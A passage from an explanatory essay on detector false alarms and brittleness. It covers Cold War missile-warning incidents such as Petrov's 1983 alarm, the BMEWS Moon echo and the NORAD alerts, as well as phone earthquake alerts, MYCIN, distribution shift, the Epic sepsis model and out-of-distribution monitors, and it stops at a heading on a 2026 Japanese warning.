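This explanation is a reconstruction, and Forden and colleagues call the clouds a "guess". Podvig reports a later explanation, that the software could not cope with reflections of the sun. Both could be true, since the clouds could have reflected the sunlight and the software could have failed to reject it. Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), a post on a website about Russia's nuclear arsenal, mentions a semi-official Russian account that puts the episode in July, but adds that this may be an error. If the July date is right, an alignment near the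 equinox could not have been the cause, which is a more serious problem for the explanation.

Forden writes that it is hard to know whether the effect was a complete surprise, and that the alignment may have been the first since the system became operational. The paths of the sun and the satellites are predictable years ahead, so the designers could have calculated when they would line up, but predicting how brightly a few high clouds would shine at that angle would have been much harder.

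A view from a second direction would have shown that the detections were reflections, and the Soviet Union apparently added one the next year. A cheaper fix would have been to ignore detections whenever the telescope pointed too close to the sun, but this would have left the satellite blind at times an attacker could also calculate.

### Looking down or looking across

The United States began launching its Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites around 1970. Each stays above a fixed point on the equator and looks down on almost half of the Earth's surface, so it has the bright background that the Soviet designers tried to avoid. The satellites use similar wavelength bands to weaken reflected sunlight, but they also rely on movement.

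A DSP satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 infrared sensors across the Earth. Each sensor records the light from squares about a kilometre wide. As Forden and colleagues describe it, a digital filter first removes parts of the picture where brightness changes only gradually from place to place. The satellite then sends every signal above a threshold to the ground, real or false. A further check compares each bright square with the same square ten seconds earlier and later. A missile has usually moved into another square by then, while most natural sources have hardly moved. The detector therefore uses heat and movement as stand-ins for a missile, and requires both.

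| | American DSP satellites | Soviet Oko satellites |
|---|---|---|
| View | Down at the whole visible Earth | Across the Earth's edge |
| Area covered | Almost half of the surface | American missile fields |
| Main protection against sunlight | Wavelength filter and a check for movement | Wavelength filter, long path through the air and a dark background |
| Infrared data sent to the ground | About 0.5 percent | Essentially all |

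The main risk of pointing a sensor down at the Earth is a constant stream of harmless detections. Anything hot or bright on almost half the planet can appear in the picture, and a source that moves or flares up quickly may pass the check for movement. These detections help explain why American officers held so many conferences in 1979 and 1980.

Looking across Earth's edge should produce fewer false detections on an ordinary day, but a rare alignment can defeat several protections at once and produce a very strong false signal. The narrow view also causes more missed launches, because the satellites cannot watch most of the ocean, where submarines might fire missiles.

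The Soviet design had an advantage after a false alarm because its satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, where engineers could use it to build a detailed record of what clouds, snow and sunlight look like from orbit. The American satellites discarded most of their raw data in space. Forden and colleagues write that changes to Russian hardware and software have since filtered out reflections like those of 1983, and they think the record could help engineers design satellites that raise fewer false alarms.

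### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

In the autumn of 1960, the United States opened the first site of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) at Thule, in Greenland. Its radars searched for missiles up to 4,800 kilometres away. Soon afterwards, the Moon came into one of the beams and the system reported a missile threat. The radars were powerful enough, and their antennas large enough, to pick up echoes from the Moon, 384,400 kilometres away.

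The harmless cause in this case was a radar echo from the Moon. A radar sends out a pulse and calculates an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return. An echo from an object 4,800 kilometres away returns in about three hundredths of a second. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and a missile-warning radar sends out dozens of new pulses in that time. If the system matches the echo to the latest pulse, the Moon appears to be an object within missile range.

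Accounts differ widely on how serious the alarm was. In a popular version, told by Wright (2015) in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the radar indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Stone and Banner also describe warnings that rose quickly to the highest level. But *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues for the Defense Department, records that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false.

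In his memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a technician who worked at Thule, offers a way to reconcile these accounts. He writes that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the echoes did not fit a missile, but that there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the system. That would explain why the warning level was high even though the computers could not calculate where any missile would land. But the memoir is not reliable on every point. McManus recalls staff locking the doors of NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, when the history by Wainstein and colleagues shows that NORAD would not have a hardened centre for years. The official history is therefore the safer guide to how the commanders reacted. Stone and Banner date the alarm to 6 September, but the official history dates it to 5 October, five days after the site became operational.

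The designers could have foreseen that the rising Moon would return radar echoes. US Army engineers had bounced radar signals off the Moon in 1946, and anyone can look up when it will rise. But McManus writes that the designers had apparently not considered this possibility.

Stone and Banner describe how an Air Force captain at Thule switched off the transmitter for the sector producing the alarms. The echoes stopped, and he correctly concluded that they came from the Moon. The test showed that the signals were reflections of the radar's own pulses, but echoes from a missile would also have stopped. The delay would have distinguished the two, because echoes from the Moon would have kept arriving for more than two seconds after the last pulse, while those from a missile would have ended almost at once.

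The permanent solution also used the delay in the Moon's echo. The contractor, the Radio Corporation of America, proposed checking how close each object's calculated orbit would come to the Earth, but this removed most of the false alarms, not all of them. A member of a Lincoln Laboratory team then suggested changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. A missile's echo would return long before the change, but by the time the Moon's echo returned, the receiver would be tuned to another frequency. Stone and Banner report that the Moon caused no more false alarms.

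This solution did not require the radar to have general intelligence. A person needed broad knowledge to think of the Moon as a possible source of echoes, but the engineers had that knowledge before they built the system, and it did not prevent the alarm.

### A falling object off Oregon, 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command post added William Odom to a conference call about a missile threat. He described the call that day in a memorandum, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). (SIOP was the American plan for nuclear war.) One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The predicted impact point was 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometres) off the coast of Oregon. No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact was passing, and the duty officer decided not to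 bring in more senior officials.

The radar at Mount Hebo, in Oregon, identified missiles by their tracks. A track is a series of echoes from which a computer calculates where an object came from and where it will land. The usual explanation for the false alarm is a used rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Like a warhead, a falling rocket body comes down at several kilometres per second, and a radar follows it for only part of its path. A small error in the measured speed or direction could make the end of an orbit look like the flight of a missile launched from the ocean.

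Odom's memorandum also shows that the system's high confidence in a track did not mean the object was a missile. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence, and it turned out to be following an object falling out of orbit. "It was accurate," Odom wrote, in the sense that the radar had measured the object well.

The cause of the Mount Hebo alarm is less certain than later accounts suggest. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that investigators had found no malfunction and did not know the cause. (An SLBM is a submarine-launched ballistic missile.) A falling Soviet object was possible, but further investigation had made it look less probable. Odom thought the cause might never be known. A year later, Hart and Goldwater gave the rocket body as the cause without mentioning doubt. They may have had the results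 of a longer investigation, but their one-sentence entry on the incident cites no evidence.

If a rocket body caused the alarm, the designers had foreseen the problem, since Odom notes that the radar's software was supposed to distinguish falling objects from missiles. The most useful extra information would have been a list of objects due to fall that morning. NORAD was in a good position to supply one because its staff also tracked satellites, as a photograph in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) shows. Such a list would not have settled every case, because varying drag in the upper atmosphere makes the time of a fall hard to predict. If something else caused the alarm, nobody knows what information would have helped.

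### Thunder and vibrating phones

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system relies on a much weaker proxy for danger than any of these radars or satellites do. It uses the accelerometer, the sensor that phones use to rotate the screen when tilted. An accelerometer responds to any movement, including vibrations from a passing lorry or a slammed door.

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen et al., 2025, Science) explains how the system gets useful alerts from phone accelerometers. A phone takes part only while it is lying still. If it registers a sudden increase in acceleration, it sends the measurement and a rough location to Google's servers. The servers then look for an earthquake whose waves would have reached the phones at the reported places and times, and declare one only if the fit is good enough. The system therefore treats a pattern of shaking that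 spreads across many phones as the sign of an earthquake, and one slammed door can't produce that pattern.

Between April 2021 and March 2024, the system detected 11,231 earthquakes, most of them too small for an alert. About 85 percent matched an entry in a conventional earthquake catalogue. The team checked the rest against other evidence, such as survey answers, reports of shaking, and phone signals. Over the same period, the system issued alerts for 1,279 events. Only three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two of them, and an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third.

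If an alert counts as true whenever there was an earthquake, the precision was 99.8 percent, far higher than in the hospital studies, even though the sensors are poor and strong earthquakes are rare. But this standard is generous. Of the people who received an alert and answered Google's survey, 85 percent had felt shaking. For at least some of the others, the alert was false by the place-by-place standard, even though the earthquake was real. For one large earthquake near Istanbul in 2025, *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* found a precision of 99 percent.

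Thunder can resemble an earthquake because it also spreads outwards from a source and shakes buildings over a wide area, but it travels much more slowly. Sound moves through air at about 0.34 kilometres per second, while the slower of the two main earthquake waves moves at about 4. A dense group of phones ought to detect the difference, though Google makes their locations less exact to protect users' privacy, which may blur it over short distances. Records of lightning strikes would also help to tell the two apart. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), Google's own account of the system, describes shaking from other causes as noise that the system has to handle, so Google's engineers certainly knew of the general problem.

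The mass notification was easier to foresee. A phone's software controls its vibration motor, so the system could ignore the accelerometer for the few seconds when the phone is shaking itself, though it would miss any real shaking that began at the same time. The designers had a particular reason to take this precaution, because earthquake alerts are themselves mass notifications, and their vibrations could otherwise look like further evidence of an earthquake.

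## Brittleness: failure outside the conditions a system was built for

A detector is brittle if its performance drops sharply outside the conditions its designers built it for and nothing in its output shows that it is outside them. The Soviet satellite system probably failed this way in 1983, when it reported sunlight in a rare alignment just as it would have reported a missile launch. A detector can have limits without being brittle. A smoke alarm with a weak battery may miss a fire, but if it chirps, its owner knows not to rely on it.

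Brittleness differs from random unreliability. A worn relay might stick once in a thousand operations, whatever the conditions, and a second relay will probably work when the first one sticks. A brittle detector fails almost every time it meets the same unfamiliar conditions, and an identical spare fails with it. Brittleness also differs from low accuracy. An inaccurate detector makes many mistakes under normal conditions, so an ordinary test reveals them, whereas a brittle detector can get an excellent score on the same test.

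Deliberate attacks are a separate problem that mainly concerns learned detectors, whose rules come from training examples instead of an engineer's formula. An attacker can make a detector give the wrong answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classes such attacks among the errors a model makes on familiar inputs. An attacker may also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose, but then the number of failures depends on the attacker's choices rather than on the weather or the time of year.

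### Cholera and common sense

Expert systems are programs that store specialists' knowledge as rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that they "usually don't recognize their own limitations".

His main example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. The user entered the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria, and MYCIN matched them against its rules. Within its field, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. But for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died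 of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

MYCIN could store information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and treatments, but it could not represent illness or death, so no rule could take into account that the patient might die before the treatment worked. However, when a user entered a bacterium that scientists had identified only after the program was completed, it returned "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere. A check for unknown words could catch the new bacterium, but not a known bacterium in a situation that the rules did not cover.

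McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, as long as the user had it and understood the program's limits. A doctor, for example, would presumably know that cholera patients also need treatment for diarrhoea. Some experts he consulted still thought the program unfit for anything but experiments, because it could not detect when a case was beyond its abilities.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) took up McCarthy's definition and described brittleness as failure on problems that a program's builders had not foreseen. They thought people cope with such problems by falling back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, and by drawing analogies with distant subjects. A doctor who has run out of ideas might think of a disease as an enemy army and try to contain it. Their project, CYC, was to spend a decade building a large store of everyday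 facts and methods of reasoning about them. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat later called the idea behind it the Breadth Hypothesis, which held that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations requires both general knowledge and analogies with distant subjects.

Broad knowledge may not be the only cure for brittleness. Brittleness also has a statistical explanation, which applies equally to detectors that do no reasoning.

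### Why a test result does not carry over

An error rate is an average over cases, weighted by how often each case occurs. Let x stand for the readings in one check and y for the truth, event or no event. P(x, y) is the probability of that combination under test conditions, and f(x) is the detector's answer. The error rate in the test is then

R_P = Σ P(x, y) × [f(x) ≠ y]

where the bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. If the combinations occur with different probabilities Q(x, y) in use, the error rate becomes R_Q, with Q in place of P. The detector has not changed, but mistakes that were rare in the test may now be common. If a situation never occurred under test conditions, R_P contains no information about it, and a million more tests under the same conditions would not add any.

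The most that can be said in general is

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ d(P, Q)

where d, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases. Suppose a detector makes mistakes in 0.1 percent of test checks, and 5 percent of checks in use are of a kind that the test did not include. If nothing else changes, the error rate in use could be anything from about 0.1 to 5.1 percent. For an event that occurs once in 100,000 checks, that range is far too wide to be useful. Engineers also cannot estimate d without data from the conditions of use, which is exactly what they lack before a detector goes into service.

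A difference between P and Q is called distribution shift. In one form, the inputs change but their meaning stays the same. For example, a program that has learned to find runways in clear daylight may later receive pictures taken in fog. The pictures still show runways, but the program has never had to find one from such faint edges.

The event a system detects may also become more or less common. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Sepsis occurred in 3.9 percent of visits to the academic hospitals and 0.9 percent of visits to the smallest ones. The model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well in both groups (areas under the ROC curve of 0.88 and 0.89). But its average precision across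 all thresholds was 25 percent in the academic hospitals and 12 percent in the smallest.

In a third form of shift, the same signs come to mean something else. The first version of the Epic model included antibiotics among its predictors. If doctors who used to prescribe antibiotics only when they suspected an infection start giving them as a precaution, an antibiotic order becomes much weaker evidence of infection. A detector can cause this shift itself. Wong and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may affect when doctors order antibiotics and cultures, which are also part of the definition researchers use to decide who had sepsis.

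### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose a detector's background noise follows a normal distribution, and its alarm threshold is four standard deviations above the average. Noise alone exceeds the threshold about once in 31,600 event-free checks. If the average noise then rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is only three standard deviations above the new average, and false alarms occur about once in 741 event-free checks, about 43 times as often.

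Most individual readings would still look ordinary after such a shift, but normal curves fall so steeply far from the average that a small move changes the tail enormously. The effect is larger for higher thresholds, as the expected numbers of false alarms in 10 million event-free checks show:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the original average | Before the shift | After the shift | Increase |
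|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13,500 | 227,500 | 17-fold |
| 4 | 317 | 13,500 | 43-fold |
| 5 | 3 | 317 | 110-fold |

A higher threshold still gives fewer false alarms both before and after the shift. But detectors for rare dangers need high thresholds to reach a useful precision, so a small change in conditions can make their measured false-alarm rates the most inaccurate. Even if the average noise stayed the same, a 25 percent increase in its spread would make the detector with a threshold of four raise about 22 times as many false alarms.

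A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. In the earlier example, the detector's readings for real events average 5.4 standard deviations above those for harmless conditions. With a threshold of four standard deviations, it detects about 92 percent of events. If a dirty sensor lowers every reading by one standard deviation, it detects only about 66 percent, while false alarms almost disappear. The operators would see fewer alarms and might well think the system had improved.

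Engineers can guard against this particular shift with little effort. The average of 100 independent background readings varies by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so a shift of a whole standard deviation is easy to detect. Many radars continuously estimate the surrounding noise and adjust their thresholds to it. This works because the engineers know which quantity may drift. It would not help with a failure like MYCIN's on cholera, where there was no known quantity to monitor.

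### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a regression formula that used the same fixed weights at every hospital. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The researchers looked back at the model's scores and counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm.

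The model raised an alarm in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Of the stays it flagged, 12 percent involved sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was only 0.63. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it seldom alerted staff to a case they had overlooked.

These poor figures do not prove that the model was brittle, because it might have done equally badly everywhere. They also differ from Epic's own results partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

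Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a later study found that the first version of the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. When Wong and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems, the first version's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The formula and the definition of sepsis were the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the patients and from how the hospitals treated and recorded them.

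More than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, although Epic had released a replacement in 2022. The second version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. All four health systems in the 2026 study had done so, and the range narrowed to between 0.82 and 0.92.

Even after local training, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To detect 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic had recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. At Michigan, that setting would have missed more than 40 percent of cases. At Emory, it would have detected more than 60 percent, but with more false alarms than a threshold of 37. If a hospital copied another's threshold and it was unsuitable,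 the software would not warn the hospital.

The mix of patients also affects performance within a single hospital system. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits in 2024, after training it on patients from the same hospitals in 2023. The area under the ROC curve was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher partly because two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients whom doctors soon sent home, and very few of those had sepsis. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the model did best in the emergency department (0.90), less well on the wards (0.82) and worst in intensive care (0.76). Scores look the same in every unit, so a nurse in intensive care cannot tell from the score that it is less reliable there.

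In the study, the model's precision also depended on how the event was defined. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, precision was 11.4 percent under the definition most common in research, but 6.8 percent under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting, which fewer patients met. Two hospitals could therefore publish quite different figures for the same model even if their patients did not differ.

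Some evidence suggests that learned detectors can keep working when they are moved to new settings. Dutta and colleagues checked performance weekly and found no decline between March and August 2024, though the period did not include a full winter. Tuttle and colleagues used the second version without local training, and its area under the ROC curve, 0.86, was within the range of the locally trained models elsewhere. None of these studies compared the model with and without local training on the same patients, so the benefit of local training remains uncertain. Valan, Prakash and colleagues, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, found that a different model, Sepsis Watch, worked well at four new sites, with areas under the curve from 0.906 to 0.960.

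Epic accepts that hospitals should test and adapt its models locally. When a 2026 review of many studies found that the models' performance varied between sites, a company spokesperson told the journalist Vaidya that most of the studies concerned first-generation models. That is a fair objection to judging the current software by the 2021 figures, but the thresholds of 14 and 37 come from the current version.

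### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers who cannot foresee every condition can at least try to make a system detect when conditions have changed. The simplest way is a written rule. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores varied too much in its own tests. The rule removes unreliable scores, but at the University of Michigan it also excluded 30 percent of the patients with sepsis from the evaluation.

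Dario and colleagues combine such a rule with two statistical checks in a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The rule uses position and attitude sensors to check that the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example within 3 nautical miles of the runway and tilted no more than 10 degrees to either side. Even this boundary was hard to apply, since only 64 percent of the 12,212 computer-generated images in the standard training set met the conditions.

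The next check runs on each picture before the runway detector does. It measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges, and rejects the picture if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. Fog or a badly adjusted camera can change these measurements even when the aircraft is where it should be, so the position rule would not detect the problem.

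The last check examines the runway detector's internal calculations. During training, it records the values that occur when the detector is right and groups them into boxes. If a new picture produces values outside every box, the check rejects the result. It can catch some mistakes on pictures that look normal, which matters because a model can fail on familiar pictures as well as succeed on unfamiliar ones.

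Other methods give each input a single score for how unfamiliar it is. Some use the model's confidence. An image classifier assigns a probability to each of its categories, and the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar if the highest probability is low. Others measure how far the model's internal representation of the image is from those of the training images. In both cases, an engineer has to choose the threshold for flagging an image.

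### The monitor's own false alarms and misses

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is also a detector, so it can raise a false alarm by flagging an ordinary input or miss an unfamiliar one. Dario and colleagues measure the share of dangerous images that a monitor accepts and the share of safe images that it rejects. If each of their four image measurements rejected 1 percent of normal images, together they would reject between 1 and 4 percent, depending on how much the rejections overlapped.

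Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested how well confidence-based monitors detect unfamiliar images on 14 image classifiers. They set each threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed, which gave a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On average, the monitors missed more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images.

A low base rate makes this worse, as it does for any detector. If one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar, fewer than 1 percent of the monitor's alarms would be true, and a driver or pilot would soon have good reason to ignore them.

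Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fully solve the problem, because the methods measure the wrong thing. Low confidence means the model cannot clearly assign an image to one of its known categories. A familiar photograph can cause this if it contains two objects, while an image from outside every category can produce high confidence. Measuring distance has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a model to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based monitor separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance (0.537), because training had never required the model to learn how dogs differ from cats.

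Larger models trained on more varied data did better, but progress was slow. On a hard comparison, any monitor using the internal descriptions of the largest model tested would still have had an error of more than 5 percent.

Other results look much better. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several methods separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures well on a standard set of small images. The unfamiliar pictures in such tests can be easy to spot, such as handwritten digits shown to a model that has learned animals and vehicles. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the difference. Error-free detection is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar conditions can produce the same input, but it can be possible if they never overlap and the data meet certain other requirements. Monitors may succeed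 on standard tests because those tests happen to be favourable in these ways.

Even a correct alarm from such a monitor may be hard to act on. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar pictures overlapped heavily. Pictures that the researchers had flipped scored much like pictures altered to deceive the model, so someone who saw only the score could not tell a harmless change from an attack.

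Monitors that check the main detector's confidence in each object can also fail when the detector misses an object entirely. If a self-driving car's software does not register a pedestrian, for example, there may be no candidate object to check, as *TRIM* (2026) points out. Monitors that examine the model's internal activity can still work in such cases, at least in principle, because the activity exists whether or not the model reports an object.

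Designers can also train a model to give low-confidence predictions on examples of unfamiliar things. When Li and colleagues tried this, the model got better at detecting new kinds of object in most of their tests. But its accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on pictures of familiar objects whose appearance had changed, for instance through noise, blur, bad weather or a poor camera.

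## False alarms that begin inside the system

A detector can also raise a false alarm because of a fault inside the system, often when nothing outside resembles the danger. A component may fail, test data may reach the live displays, or a software update may disable a safeguard. ShakeAlert's 2025 warning of a nonexistent Nevada earthquake, for example, came partly from faulty signals. In other cases, the software processes a real signal wrongly. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs may not help, because the fault can arise after the sensors have worked correctly.

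### Simulated missiles at NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's main command post. The data came from a simulated attack, which made the alarm more convincing than most. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a pattern that operators could only read as an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Programmers design such simulations to look real, so an automatic plausibility check would probably have accepted the data.

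According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile launch crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. After about six minutes, satellite data failed to confirm the attack.

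NORAD was testing its new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. People still tell the story this way, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. A State Department cable later that month mentioned part of a test tape, so a tape may well have been involved, but the cable did not blame an operator for choosing the wrong one. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

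Better labels and training might have been enough if a careless operator had loaded the wrong tape, but the simulation could reach the live displays because NORAD was testing software on the same system that warned of real attacks. NORAD's staff had already recognised this danger and asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. Funding for a separate test facility came only after the alert. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, puts its cost at $16 million. The facility was a working equivalent of the system in Cheyenne Mountain, with no electrical connection to it, and began operating in September 1980.

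In the meantime, test data went out as real at least twice more. Memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both incidents. On 5 March 1980, engineers were checking a new West Coast radar that was not yet in service. Its computer matched a simulated target to a real one, and the result went to NORAD. The next day, during a test of the links between a satellite ground station and the command posts, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. The memoranda differ on whether he misunderstood his instructions or received the wrong ones. Staff recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. For the second test, they had notified everyone involved 72 hours in advance and switched on warning lights to show a test was under way. On 14 March, NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards"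 would prevent a repetition of the November alert.

A separate test facility would have prevented the November alert, but probably not the mistake with the switch. Engineers can test new software on a copy of the system, but they must eventually test the real lines to the command posts too. The advance notice on 6 March was therefore a useful safeguard in its own right.

### Wrong digits in a routine message, 1980

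NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines between them worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A minicomputer put results from NORAD's main computers into this format. In late May 1980, the minicomputer began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The first false display lasted six seconds. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that on 28 May a screen at the Strategic Air Command had shown 2,020 missiles. The only action anyone took was to start a technical investigation.

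At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, screens at the Pentagon's main command post began to show missiles too. By then NORAD had told the Strategic Air Command that it had no sign of a launch, and officers at all the command posts soon judged the data false. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because takeoff was part of the procedure for a threat assessment conference. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

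Engineers added a program to recognise the error if it returned. Hart and Goldwater recount that NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the new program did not catch the false messages. The system was still connected to the other command posts, so bomber crews started their engines again. That alert ended after 17 minutes.

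Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit, a type 74175, but nobody could demonstrate that it was the cause. Its pins were tarnished, but several laboratories concluded that the tarnish had not contributed. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again under test. Ford Aerospace, one of the system's contractors, still concluded that the chip was the cause, which is plausible because a chip can fail intermittently and then behave normally in a laboratory.

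The 2s may also explain a well-known anecdote. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that a 3 a.m. telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200 in a second call. Just before Brzezinski was going to call the president, he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, and the fault could have produced the figure of 2,200. The figure of 250 does not fit, but Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and one of them may have misremembered it.

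### Why the format mattered more than the chip

Computers store digits as patterns of bits. In the usual codes, 0 ends in 0000 and 2 ends in 0010, so one wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2. NORAD sent line checks constantly, and an error of this kind could turn any of them into a report of an attack.

Suppose NORAD sent a line check every second, or about 31.5 million a year, and the equipment corrupted one message in 10 million. The command posts would receive about three false reports of an attack each year. If the line checks had their own format, the same equipment would produce about three garbled line checks a year, and a technician would look into them. Replacing the chip would have removed one source of wrong bits but left every other component able to produce the same alarm. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that its computers or communications equipment might send out false information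 two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June.

NORAD also could not see the data it was sending. Its own screens received data by a route that bypassed the faulty minicomputer, so they stayed clear while the Strategic Air Command's screens showed hundreds of missiles.

Hart and Goldwater and GAO describe the repairs:

| Repair | Effect |
|---|---|
| Line checks in a separate format | A corrupted check no longer looks like an attack |
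| Software that traces each message through its preparation | Detects any difference between the original data and the outgoing message |
| Parity and cyclic redundancy checks | Detect errors that arise in transmission |
| A display and an alarm at NORAD for outgoing warnings | Staff see what the other command posts receive |
| Release of outgoing warnings by NORAD's commander | No warning goes out without a decision |
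| A new rule for the Strategic Air Command's duty officer | In most conditions, the officer compares NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before alerting bomber crews |

In a cyclic redundancy check, the sender treats the message as a string of bits, divides it by a fixed pattern, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. A single wrong bit always changes the remainder. With a 16-bit remainder, a common length, about one randomly scrambled message in 65,000 would pass the check.

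But the check can only catch errors introduced after the sender calculates the remainder. If the faulty minicomputer had changed a 0 to a 2 and then calculated the remainder, the receiver would have found nothing wrong. So NORAD also needed software to compare the finished message with the data that went into it.

NORAD temporarily switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Technicians also checked more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and corrected wiring errors, but none of these errors had any known connection with the false alerts.

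GAO blamed the alerts of November and June on faulty procedures and insufficient software checks, and judged that NORAD could have prevented them. It was less hopeful about preventing false alarms from radars that misread a real object, because no system can cover every exception. The distinction is useful because engineers know what their own equipment is supposed to send and can check whether it did.

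The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the official explanations were too convenient. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes for alerts that were symptoms of more serious problems in the design of the command system. The refusal to pay for a separate test computer supports his view of the November 1979 alert. The line-check format also supports him, because it was a design decision.

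### Japan's magnitude 9.9 warning, 2026

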